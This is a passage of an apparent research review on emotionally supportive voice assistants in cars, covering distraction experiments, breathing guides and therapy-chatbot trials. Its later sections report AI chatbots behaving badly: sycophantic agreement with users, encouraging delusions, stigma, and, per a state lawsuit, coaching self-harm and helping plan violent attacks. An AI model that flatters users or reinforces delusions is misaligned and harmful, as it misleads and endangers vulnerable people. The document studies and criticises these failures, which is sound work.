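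Small talk made the assistant feel more intimate, while the task agent made drivers feel pressured. According to Stevens News, most participants felt uncomfortable when a voice started talking to them and felt they had to answer. These results concern how much participants liked the assistant, and neither account reports an effect on mood or driving.

The two accounts also differ on which drivers preferred which assistant. According to the paper's abstract, novice drivers favoured the control agent, while experienced drivers preferred small talk, to ward off boredom or sleepiness. Stevens News reports that less experienced drivers responded much more favourably to offers of help and chat. The abstract deserves more weight because the researchers wrote it. But each driver in the main experiment met only one assistant, so there were about six people per assistant, and perhaps three once they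 are divided by experience, which is too few to settle the matter.

For *Driving With Empathy*, Gong and Wang (2025) interviewed 20 novice drivers who had driven fewer than 50 times since getting their licence. Almost all described emotional stress at the wheel, for example from tailgaters or critical passengers. One wanted the assistant to say "it's okay, relax" instead of pointing out a mistake. Another said that AI doesn't get impatient and scold as people do. Yet several wanted the assistant to say little when they were tense, and one wanted complete quiet while reversing. The novices were describing what they imagined they would like, and they might react differently to a real voice.

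*I'm Always Here* (2025), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes a companion built after interviews with 22 novice drivers. The companion monitors the driver's expressions and offers guidance and emotional support through speech and an animated figure, without waiting for a wake word. Twenty people tried it in a simulator and rated it positively for interaction, emotional support and overall satisfaction. The published abstract does not report a comparison with another assistant or with silence, or any effect on driving. People who rated emotional support highly may have felt calmer, or may have liked the idea and the friendly animation.

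A companion that responds to a worried face is likely to speak just when some of Gong and Wang's interviewees wanted it to be quiet. To work well, it would have to distinguish a driver who is worried about work from one who is worried about a parking space.

In *Driving with voices* (Zou, Alnajjar and colleagues, 2025), 84 people in a simulator heard reminders in a higher (alto) or lower (bass) voice and in a casual or "frozen" style, the linguistic term for the most formal, fixed kind of language. The frozen style in the higher voice produced more stress and mental load, and style affected emotions more than pitch did. The sample is larger than in the other experiments here, but the study compares voices with each other. It suggests that a badly chosen voice can add to a driver's stress, but it doesn't show whether a well-chosen one can relieve stress that the driver brought into the car.

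### Company on real roads

*Beyond Voice Assistants* (Li, Urquhart and colleagues, 2024) tested drivers in real traffic, since a simulator leaves out most of what makes driving lonely or frightening. Ten people in China each drove a NIO car for about 27 minutes, past schools, shops and crowded junctions. For the first half, a blanket covered Nomi, the dashboard robot, so drivers could hear the assistant but not see it. The blanket then came off for a similar stretch of road.

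When Nomi was visible, satisfaction rose from 2.4 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. Stress fell from 2.1 to 1.6 and mental workload from 2.3 to 1.6. One woman, who usually feels more at ease with her boyfriend in the passenger seat, said Nomi made her feel "relatively secure" in a crowded street near a shopping centre. Another driver compared it to a pet that stays quiet unless you want to talk. The researchers did not measure driving performance.

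These are large differences for an experiment of ten people, but the design favours Nomi. Everyone drove first with Nomi under a blanket, so they were more used to the car and the assistant when they drove with it visible. Uncovering the robot also made it fairly obvious what the researchers were interested in. When the participants later rated Nomi's personality, all ten gave it the highest possible mark for warmth, which suggests that they were somewhat eager to please, or at least that the scale was too short to be informative.

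Trust in the assistant's answers rose from 2.6 to 4.3, though the same software gave them. A friendly face may therefore make an assistant seem more trustworthy without making it more trustworthy. One participant thought that Nomi's cute appearance would make him lower his guard and reveal private details, whereas the counselling study mentioned earlier found the opposite for a chatbot with a visual cue. The participant's comment is weak evidence, because he made it after an interviewer had raised the risk of leaks and praised his answers with "Perfect" and "Wonderful".

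Only one trial of a companion-like voice in cars lasted for weeks, and Hume AI, the company that sells the voice, reported it. Hume's software responds to the emotion in a user's speech. *Voice AI for Automotive UX* (Wang, 2025) describes the company's four-week study with an unnamed carmaker from the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Drivers used two versions of Hume's assistant. One gave quick answers about traffic, weather and news. The other encouraged emotional reflection, responded with empathy, and brought up concerns from the driver's earlier conversations.

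The share of users who preferred the practical version fell from 40% to 18%, and engagement with it dropped by 55%. Preference for the version with a personality rose from 24% to 43%, and engagement with it rose by 79%. Hume does not say how many people took part, how it chose them or how it measured engagement. The two preferences total 64% at the start and 61% at the end, and Hume does not explain what the other users wanted. The company also changed several things at once, so even if the figures are right, drivers may have liked the memory and been indifferent to the empathy.

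More engagement is a commercial success for Hume, but it isn't evidence that drivers benefited. If engagement means time spent talking, an assistant can increase it by asking more questions or taking longer to get to the point. People may also talk more because they are getting lonelier, or because the car has begun to replace a friend they used to call on the way home. One user told Hume that family and friends "aren't always free" but that the assistant always was. The assistant may have been welcome help on a bad evening, or the user may have been starting a habit of not calling anyone. To tell which, Hume would have needed to ask drivers about mood, loneliness and contact with other people before and after the trial, and compare their answers with those of drivers without the assistant. Wang reports none of this, nor any measure of driving.

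### Breathing exercises

Some researchers have tried to calm drivers without talking about their feelings. Slow breathing can reduce stress, and researchers can measure it directly. In *Just Breathe* (2018), Paredes, Zhou and colleagues tested what they call the first guided slow breathing exercise for drivers. They put 24 people in a simulator, in the city or on a highway, with the car either driving itself or under manual control. Both voice and touch guidance could slow a driver's breathing.

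A breathing exercise that works may also distract the driver. Zepf, El Haouij and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Personalized Just-in-time Auditory Breathing Guides and Potential Safety Implications*, played breathing guides to 24 people driving in a simulator. When drivers followed a guide consciously, their breathing slowed more, but they also made more mistakes. The effect varied with personality and driving experience, so an exercise that suits one driver may not suit another. Lee, Elhaouij and Picard (2021), in *AmbientBreath*, developed a less obtrusive guide that works through several senses at once.

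Other researchers have moved from simulators to moving cars. *On-road guided slow breathing interventions for car commuters* (Balters, Landay and Paredes, 2019) and *Calm Commute* (Balters, Mauriello and colleagues, 2020) studied short breathing exercises guided by touch. The studies help test whether people can do these exercises in a moving car, but not whether a talking assistant could lead one safely.

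All of this work is older than Grok's Meditation mode. A product like that can talk for as long as the driver wants, whereas the researchers tested short, fixed exercises. Slower breathing for a few minutes is also a modest result. It may make a journey more pleasant, but it is weak evidence that a driver with panic attacks would have fewer of them.

### What a short session can show

Short experiments work well for finding immediate problems, such as a formal voice that causes stress, a chatty one that drivers feel obliged to answer, or a coloured light that makes them wander in their lane. Drivers don't need to have a serious personal problem for these effects to appear. Short experiments are also a reasonable way to study anger at other drivers, since it is usually brief.

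Sadness is harder to reproduce in an experiment, because people who have watched five minutes of sad clips know why they are sad and expect it to pass. Braun and colleagues came closer to real life by using personal memories, but the feelings still faded when the car did nothing. A test with no comparison group, such as the test of the companion for novice drivers, could therefore make almost any voice look helpful. Troubles that drivers bring from work or home, such as the end of a marriage, may not fade in the same way, and a kind remark may help only briefly.

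Drivers' first impressions may not last. If Hume's figures are right, the practical assistant was more popular at first, but engagement with it fell by more than half within four weeks. An experimenter who tested both versions for only one afternoon would have recommended the wrong one. Engagement with the personality version could also fall in its third month, once drivers have heard most of its ways of expressing sympathy.

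To test fairly whether a car voice gives lasting support, researchers would recruit drivers with a continuing worry and follow them for months. Some would have a companion-like assistant, and others a practical one or just the radio. The researchers would ask how people were sleeping and coping at home, whether they still talked to their friends, and how much they liked the car. Trials of therapy chatbots come closer to this, though their participants usually aren't driving.

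## Experiments on emotional conversation while driving

The drivers who steered more steadily with CARA, the ChatGPT-based assistant, rarely told it anything personal. Evidence on more painful conversations comes largely from studies of hands-free phone calls and of drivers answering an experimenter's questions. Like an in-car assistant, a caller is only a voice and usually can't see the road. But a caller can take offence at silence, so drivers may feel more obliged to keep talking to a person than to software.

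### How talk interferes with driving

A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road can still miss a red light because their mind is on something else. Researchers call this loss of attention to driving cognitive distraction. Conversation can cause it because choosing words and following a reply take attention the driver also needs to judge gaps and notice brake lights.

Speaking tends to interfere with driving more than listening does. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) cite two simulator studies on this, including Rann and Almor's *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance* (2022), which measured steering from moment to moment while people did verbal tasks. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* reports that when people talk, their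 eyes take slightly longer to find and settle on what they need to see. A driver discussing a divorce may talk for most of the journey, much longer than it takes to ask for directions.

Some conversation also leads drivers to picture what is being discussed. In the University of Sussex's *Think talking on your hands-free while driving is safe?* (2016), psychologist Graham Hole gives the example of a caller asking where the blue file is, which makes the driver picture the room. He adds that drivers may picture the caller's face too. On this theory, imagining a scene uses some of the same brain resources as seeing one, so drivers take in less of the road.

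Briggs, Hole and Land tested the theory in two experiments, reported in *Imagery-inducing distraction leads to cognitive tunnelling and deteriorated driving performance* (2016). In the first, 60 people watched films of driving and responded to hazards. One group did nothing else, while two others also judged whether spoken statements were true. One of these two groups heard statements that call up a picture, such as a comparison of the sizes of two banknotes, and the other heard plain factual statements, such as the number of days in a leap year. Both groups reacted more slowly than the undistracted group, noticed fewer hazards, and more often looked straight at a hazard without noticing it, and these effects were stronger in the group that heard the picture statements.

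In the second experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 46 people watching 16 films, eight of which contained hazards. Half of the participants also followed spoken instructions to move around an imaginary grid. This group's gaze stayed on a small area straight ahead, an effect called visual tunnelling, and they missed more hazards at the edges.

Nobody in these experiments had to steer, and neither task was much like a conversation. The university's article also presents hands-free calls as no less distracting than hand-held ones, but neither experiment included a hand-held phone. The results matter for confiding because personal stories often involve describing scenes. For example, a driver describing a quarrel probably pictures the kitchen where it happened, though a familiar memory may take less effort to picture than an imaginary grid.

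Distracted drivers may be especially likely to miss unexpected hazards. Briggs, Hole and Turner (2017), in *The impact of attentional set and situation awareness on dual tasking driving performance*, showed people films containing unexpected items, some that belonged on a road and some that did not. The Open University's *Improving road safety*, a summary of the team's research, reports that distracted participants relied on their expectations of normal driving and missed even conspicuous things that did not fit. Savage and colleagues, however, found that distraction changed people's eye movements and reduced visual processing in the brain but did not stop them from detecting hazards.

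### When the subject is upsetting

Emotional conversation is hard to test because a subject that upsets one person may bore another. For *Emotionally involving telephone conversations lead to driver error and visual tunnelling*, Briggs, Hole and Land (2011) recruited 26 people, half of whom were terrified of spiders, so that a conversation about spiders would frighten only that half. Everyone drove a simulator at 50 miles per hour, once without distraction and once while talking about spiders on a hands-free phone.

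Both groups drove worse during the call, according to Live Science's *Talking About Spiders Could Cause Car Crashes*. But those with the phobia made more errors, such as failing to signal or hitting something, and had more trouble keeping to their assigned speed limit. Their heart rates showed more strain, and their gaze narrowed to the area immediately ahead.

This is fairly direct evidence that emotion makes a call more distracting, since everyone discussed the same subject. But the groups were small, and fear of spiders is very different from grief or shame. One question also asked whether people could imagine the feeling of a spider on them, which someone with a phobia may do more vividly. The extra harm could have come from fear, more vivid imagining or both.

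In *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors*, Pavlidis, Dcosta and colleagues (2016) analysed 59 drivers, 30 aged 18 to 27 and 29 over 60. Each drove the same 10.9 kilometres of simulated highway under four conditions, in random order, past roadworks and heavy oncoming traffic. One drive had no added distraction. In the other three, drivers answered maths and logic problems, answered emotional questions, or texted back words the researchers sent them.

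Drivers faced each distraction twice, for about 160 seconds each time. The emotional questions were mild for the first 20 or 30 seconds, then became more pointed. A thermal camera measured sweat around the nose, a sign of stress. The simulator recorded how much drivers turned the wheel and how far the car drifted within or out of its lane. The table compares each distraction with the undistracted drive.

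| Distraction | Stress | Steering movements | Furthest straying from lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and logic problems | Higher | Larger | Smaller in one spell |
| Emotional questions | Higher | Larger | Smaller in both spells |
| Texting | Higher | Larger | Larger in both spells |

Emotional questions made drivers tenser and their steering more erratic, but they kept more closely to their lane. Pavlidis and colleagues suggest that stress makes drivers jerk the wheel, and that the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in handling conflicting impulses, corrects these movements. In this account, the correction works only while the eyes and hands are free to guide the car, and texting keeps interrupting them, so the errors go uncorrected.

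The researchers did not measure brain activity, so this explanation is speculative. It also explains why emotional questions did no harm better than it explains why drivers kept to their lane better than usual. The paper acknowledges that practice may have affected the results despite the random order. The questions may not have been very upsetting, since drivers rated the emotional drive as more demanding than the undistracted one on only three of six scales, not including frustration. Pavlidis and colleagues expect that extreme emotion would make driving unsafe, but they could hardly test that ethically.

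Keeping to a lane is also only part of driving, and these four drives had no sudden emergencies. A driver whose gaze has narrowed to the road straight ahead might hold the lane very well but miss a child at the kerb, so the results don't contradict the experiments on missed hazards.

A final drive did include an emergency, in which the car accelerated by itself from a red light towards another vehicle. Beforehand, 33 of the drivers had to text and then answer maths and emotional questions while still texting, and they strayed badly from their lane, while the other 26 drove undisturbed. The paper reports that distraction made no difference to the risk of crashing, but nearly everyone crashed, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

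### From simulators to real roads

The wider research mostly finds that phone calls impair simulated driving. Boboc, Voinea and colleagues (2022), in *Talking on the Phone While Driving*, reviewed 83 simulator studies with 4,254 participants. People on the phone generally reacted more slowly, anticipated hazards less well and committed more traffic violations. In some studies, short, simple conversations had no effect, but longer and more complex ones affected driving. One study found that hands-free calls changed driving more than alcohol did.

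Conversations in which people confide are often long and complex, so this pattern is a reason for caution. But the review mentions only two studies that used emotionally involving conversations, compared with 16 that used mathematical tasks. Those tasks are a convenient way to occupy someone's mind, but they don't evoke the strong emotions that confiding can.

Studies of everyday driving are more reassuring. Researchers fit cars or lorries with cameras and sensors and record ordinary journeys. Monk and colleagues list seven analyses in which conversation was not associated with a higher risk of a crash or near-crash. They suggest that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more room or pausing the conversation during difficult manoeuvres. Google funded their paper, and two of its five authors work there. One of them, Gregory Fitch, also co-wrote two of the seven analyses.

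These analyses may not apply to upsetting conversation, even if they are right about conversation in general. As Monk and colleagues describe them, they do not distinguish routine calls from upsetting ones. A distressed driver may also be worse at compensating, because stopping in the middle of a painful story to deal with a junction takes some self-control.

Monk and colleagues also tested Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 people to obtain a balanced group of 24. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every few seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a switch on one finger. Drivers missed 29% of the vibrations when they were only following a map on the screen, and 43% during both a hands-free call and a Gemini conversation of several turns. They missed 52% when they did sums while memorising words.

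The paper concludes that the results support the safe use of such assistants in cars, because Gemini was about as demanding as a hands-free call. That conclusion depends on the everyday-driving studies being right about calls. In the same results, conversation with Gemini increased the share of missed vibrations by half. The test is also poor at distinguishing moderately demanding tasks, as the paper acknowledges, so it could have missed a difference between Gemini and a call.

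Drivers' glances at the screen averaged well under a second, and their mental load did not build up over conversations of up to six minutes. But the average conversation lasted just over two minutes, and the route avoided highways and heavy traffic. Participants could choose their own subjects or use suggested ones, and were not asked to discuss anything upsetting. The experiment is therefore good evidence about asking Gemini ordinary questions, but weak evidence about talking for half an hour about a bereavement.

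### Passengers, callers and assistants

A passenger who sees a lorry pulling out can stop talking, but a caller can't see the road and keeps talking. Bond and colleagues cite a 2008 simulator study by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer in which drivers made fewer errors while talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone. The passengers paused or changed the subject when driving became demanding. Charlton (2008) calls this "conversation suppression" in *Distractive effects of cellphone use*, a report for New Zealand's transport agency. Hole adds that gestures and expressions make it easier to talk in person.

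The University of Illinois' *Talking while driving safest with someone who can see what you see* describes a study that used a simulator and a videophone, and its title states the main finding. This suggests that seeing the road is more important than being in the car, so a remote conversation partner may also help, which is encouraging for anyone designing an assistant.

The advantage of passengers is disputed, however. Monk and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Caird and others that pooled many experiments and found passengers and phone calls about equally harmful to reaction times and lane-keeping. *Distracted driving*, by the IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, describes the crash risk of interacting with passengers as not well established. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between passengers. A passenger who is an experienced driver might be more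 likely to fall silent at a roundabout than one in the middle of an argument.

Present assistants are probably more like callers. When a learner driver stopped suddenly in front of the car in Monk and colleagues' experiment, the experimenter had to pause the conversation with Gemini. To do as well as a careful passenger, an assistant would need:

- a view of the road and traffic, from the car's cameras or other sensors
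- some measure of how busy the driver is, for example from gaze and steering
- the ability to stop mid-sentence, stay quiet and return to the subject later.

The last of these is difficult because an assistant that treats a pause as the end of the driver's turn may start its reply just when the driver has gone quiet to join a motorway. A sympathetic follow-up question can make this worse by prompting the driver to speak again. *LLMs in the Loop*, a 2026 survey of driver monitoring with language models, found only a few studies that combine detecting the driver's state with reasoning about the situation.

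Bond and colleagues suggest that CARA's drivers may have managed the problem themselves by starting conversations when the road was easy. That helps with short questions, but the road can become difficult partway through a long conversation.

### When talking might help

The case for conversation is strongest for drowsy drivers. Besides the late-night experiment described earlier, Bond and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Atchley, Chan and Gregersen in which people drove for 80 to 90 minutes. Those who did a verbal task only in the last part of the drive kept to their lane better. Such a task need not be emotional, so a quiz might work as well as an intimate conversation, though neither replaces sleep.

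The argument is less direct for angry drivers. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, a Chinese study, links anger to crashes through the risky driving that goes with it. An assistant that calmed a driver could therefore make the journey safer, but one that encouraged the driver to dwell on being cut up by another car might make it more dangerous. Sadness may also matter. In *The Effects of the Driver's Mental State and Passenger Compartment Conditions on Driving Performance and Driving Stress*, 17 drivers who rated themselves as sad had more accidents on average than 33 who did not, though the groups' stress and acceleration did not differ significantly. The study compared different people, so it cannot show that cheering someone up would prevent an accident.

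An upset driver may be distracted even when silent. Replaying a bad meeting presumably produces mental pictures that compete with the road for attention, as conversation does. A useful experiment would therefore compare talking about the meeting with brooding over it in silence. The BMW experiment described earlier had no silent condition, because its participants retold a painful memory aloud on every drive. The same comparison would be useful for lonely drivers, since the studies here do not show whether loneliness itself affects driving or whether an assistant's company would improve it.

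### How automation changes the risk

In all these experiments, people drove manually or watched films as if they were driving. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Distracted drivers are less likely to drift out of the lane in such a car. However, their main job is to notice hazards the car fails to detect, such as a mattress on the road, and distracted people seem to be particularly bad at noticing the unexpected. They may also get less warning that their attention has lapsed, because the car keeps driving smoothly.

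Conversation could still help in a partially automated car by keeping a bored driver awake. It is unclear whether this benefit outweighs the harm, so there is little basis for assuming that partial automation makes a difficult conversation safe.

More highly automated cars may let people stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, tested an assistant for these handovers with 28 people in a simulator, comparing ordinary takeover requests with a two-way conversation about the driving. An assistant discussing a bereavement would have to drop the subject and get the person to look up before handing over control. Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that about six seconds of looking at the road is enough to rebuild awareness of it after a glance at a screen, but someone who has been crying may need longer.

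Passengers in a fully driverless car don't have to drive, so an emotional conversation, such as one about a divorce, creates no risk of distracted driving.

A driver who has parked somewhere safe can talk without risking a crash, but one who talks at a red light may still be distracted after driving off. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet describes research at the University of Utah in which 257 drivers tested the voice systems in 2015 cars and another 65 tested phone assistants. Distraction could last for up to 27 seconds after a task ended, long enough for a car at 30 miles per hour to travel about 360 metres.

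Those older systems were often frustrating to use, so the effect may be shorter with a modern assistant. Pavlidis and colleagues found that steering remained worse for a while after texting and after the second spell of maths and logic problems, but they did not report this for emotional questions. However, they averaged steering over at least two minutes, which could have hidden a brief effect. Waiting a minute or two before setting off therefore seems sensible after an upsetting conversation in a parked car.

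## Trials and safety tests of chatbots as therapists

Most people in trials of therapy chatbots typed on a phone or computer. They could reread a reply, put the phone down or press a button for help, and a driver can do none of these safely. The trials are still the best evidence on whether talking to software relieves distress, because researchers measured people's symptoms over weeks.

### The Therabot trial

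Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States began developing a therapy chatbot called Therabot in 2019. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and for another four weeks they could start conversations themselves.

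Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of the chatbot Therabot with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

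The percentages compare users with themselves at the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and some would have improved anyway, so Therabot's own contribution was probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Dartmouth's article gives no figures for the waiting list. A small British trial, *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, shows how much a comparison group can matter. About two-thirds of its 76 patients, all waiting for talking therapy on the NHS, received a chatbot called Wysa. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, though 30 patients dropped out.

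Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, described the results as comparable to outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so that comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

Jacobson also personally monitored all of Therabot's messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 of the chatbot's replies. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line. Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

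Some of the benefit could carry over to a car. People used Therabot more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, and an in-car assistant is also available when someone drives away from a bad meeting. The crisis button would be harder to use, because a driver shouldn't be reading a screen. Advice may also help less when a driver half hears it at a junction than when someone reads it twice at home.

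### Larger trials and combined results

In a much larger trial in Israel, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*) randomly assigned 977 distressed university students to a therapy chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The table shows average scores on standard questionnaires, where higher numbers mean worse symptoms.

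| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression at start | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai's users ended up about two points less anxious than the other groups on a 21-point scale. More than half of that gap arose because the other students became more anxious, so Kai may have protected students through a stressful few months more than it relieved the anxiety they already had. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than the waiting list, which makes Kai's advantage over group therapy less impressive. For depression, Kai did better than the waiting list, but its difference from group therapy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

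The differences from the waiting list persisted three months later, though only 64% of students completed that assessment. The trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders and those already in psychotherapy. As with Therabot, the software had human oversight. Licensed clinicians reviewed the signs of acute distress that it flagged.

Combined results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, which would leave the average user less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). A stricter statistical method could not rule out zero effect. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed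 people for more than three months.

Two other analyses also found a benefit for depression but no reliable one for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers 10 trials, and *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* covers 15 trials with 1,737 participants. The analyses may share trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 15-trial analysis, better-quality studies reported larger effects, so the benefit is less likely to be a product of poor research.

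In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026), Yesil reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year.

The closest of these studies to a conversation in a car involved Clare, a therapy chatbot that people could text or talk to by phone. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, began with 348 active users. Only 53 were still using Clare and answering questionnaires after four weeks, and 21 after eight. Among the 53, calls fell from 1.77 per person in the first week to 0.40 in the fourth and lasted about three minutes on average. None relied on calls alone. Of the 21, 18 used Clare at home and two "on the go".

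Some symptoms improved among those who stayed, but the study had no comparison group, and people who found Clare useless had little reason to stay. The data date from 2023 and 2024, and newer voices may hold people's interest better. Still, most of those who stayed used both speech and text when they had the choice, whereas a driver on the move can only talk.

### From a supervised app to a general assistant

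Most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose chatbots rather than therapy chatbots like Therabot. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 people who use AI this way. About 74% used ChatGPT and 20% used Gemini.

The Therabot trial does not show that such assistants are safe or effective, because it tested a specially trained chatbot under staff supervision. The researchers had written training conversations based on established therapy and checked that over 90% of an earlier version's replies followed good practice. They knew their users' diagnoses, could read every message, and had staff ready to step in. Jacobson told MedPath that the trial was "quite the opposite" of a validation of commercial therapy apps.

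One trial suggests that the specialised training may matter less than the supervision. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot. The ChatGPT users were told to talk about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week. Participants could speak or type to either chatbot.

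After three weeks, depression had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT, compared with no chatbot. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either chatbot, nor did the measures of anxiety and well-being. The groups were too small to show that the two chatbots work equally well, but the results give no reason to pay for a specialised one.

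A general assistant in a car might therefore help some mildly distressed drivers about as much as a therapy app would. But Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and recorded no safety incidents, so their trial provides little evidence on what ChatGPT does when someone is in danger. They also told participants to set aside time for these conversations, whereas a driver might mention a divorce on the way to the supermarket.

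It is also unclear which kind of chatbot people will keep using. In Kuta's trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions, against 39% of the ChatMind group. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot with 45 students, found the reverse, with average weekly adherence of 71% for a purpose-built mindfulness coach and 42% for a general chatbot.

### Stigma, delusions and unsafe replies

A chatbot can do well on average in a trial even if it occasionally says something dangerous, so researchers also test replies directly. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) examined whether models such as GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, met the standards expected of a therapist. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and serious conditions,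 for example by encouraging delusions.

Larger and newer models had the same problems at the time. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models should not replace therapists, partly because a therapeutic relationship needs someone with an identity and something at stake. The findings about bad replies can go out of date, but the objection about stakes would remain even if every reply were faultless.

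OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards and how much the update reduced undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians' ratings.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
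|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The improvement is particularly large for severe symptoms, the category that covers the sort of failure Moore and colleagues found with delusions. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, used the definitions to train the model and then graded it against them. The clinicians' judgements are more persuasive because they did not depend on an automated grader, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians also found smaller improvements. In conversations that OpenAI had chosen to be hard, bad answers about suicide fell by 52%, so nearly half remained.

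*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored chatbot sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt therapy techniques to the individual. A driver can hear the empathy immediately but may take weeks to notice that the advice doesn't fit.

Users also bring up physical symptoms, and Grok has a doctor mode. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions. They rated 21.6% of the answers from Claude, the best of four models, as problematic, and 43.2% of those from Llama, the worst. The questions were about general medicine, so the results are only indirect evidence on therapy, and at least one of the models, GPT-4o, was already old.

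These scores may not hold in a car, because the assistant may use a different model and the carmaker can add its own instructions, such as to keep answers short. Short answers are less distracting, but they might omit a question that would have revealed how ill someone was.

### Loneliness, dependence and agreement

Lonely people may benefit most from a chatbot, but they may also be the most vulnerable to its harms. In the Israeli trial, students with high loneliness used Kai about twice as much as those with low loneliness and improved more. Their extra use statistically accounted for their greater reduction in anxiety. But Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AI could discourage people from building human relationships.

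By contrast, Schäfer and colleagues found that lonelier and more distressed people used Clare less. Average loneliness among those who stayed for four weeks rose slightly, from 6.19 to 6.67 on a scale from 3 to 9. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that loneliness fell among users of another purpose-built chatbot. Neither study had a comparison group, so the chatbots may not have caused either change.

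Heavy use, like Hume's engagement figures, is hard to interpret. OpenAI looks for signs that someone has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened attachment. In a reply that OpenAI offers as a good example, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them.

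An AI companion in a car could encourage dependence by becoming part of a routine. Someone who commutes alone can talk to it twice a day, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment, daily personal chats were enough to shift preferences towards AI. However, the length of the commute limits each conversation, while a chat on a phone in bed has no such limit.

Another danger is that the assistant agrees too readily with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. A driver who has just quarrelled with her husband gives the assistant only her side. If it agrees that he is selfish, she may feel better for the rest of the journey and arrive home angrier. A good friend might ask what her husband had said. Sycophancy is most serious when the user's belief is delusional, and Moore and colleagues thought it probably explained why models encouraged such beliefs.

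SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review in which Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and others examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. They concluded that it was still unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users. Users' satisfaction ratings may not help much to settle this, since people tend to enjoy being told they are right.

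### What US states allege against OpenAI

The most serious claims about harm come from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached users to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks.

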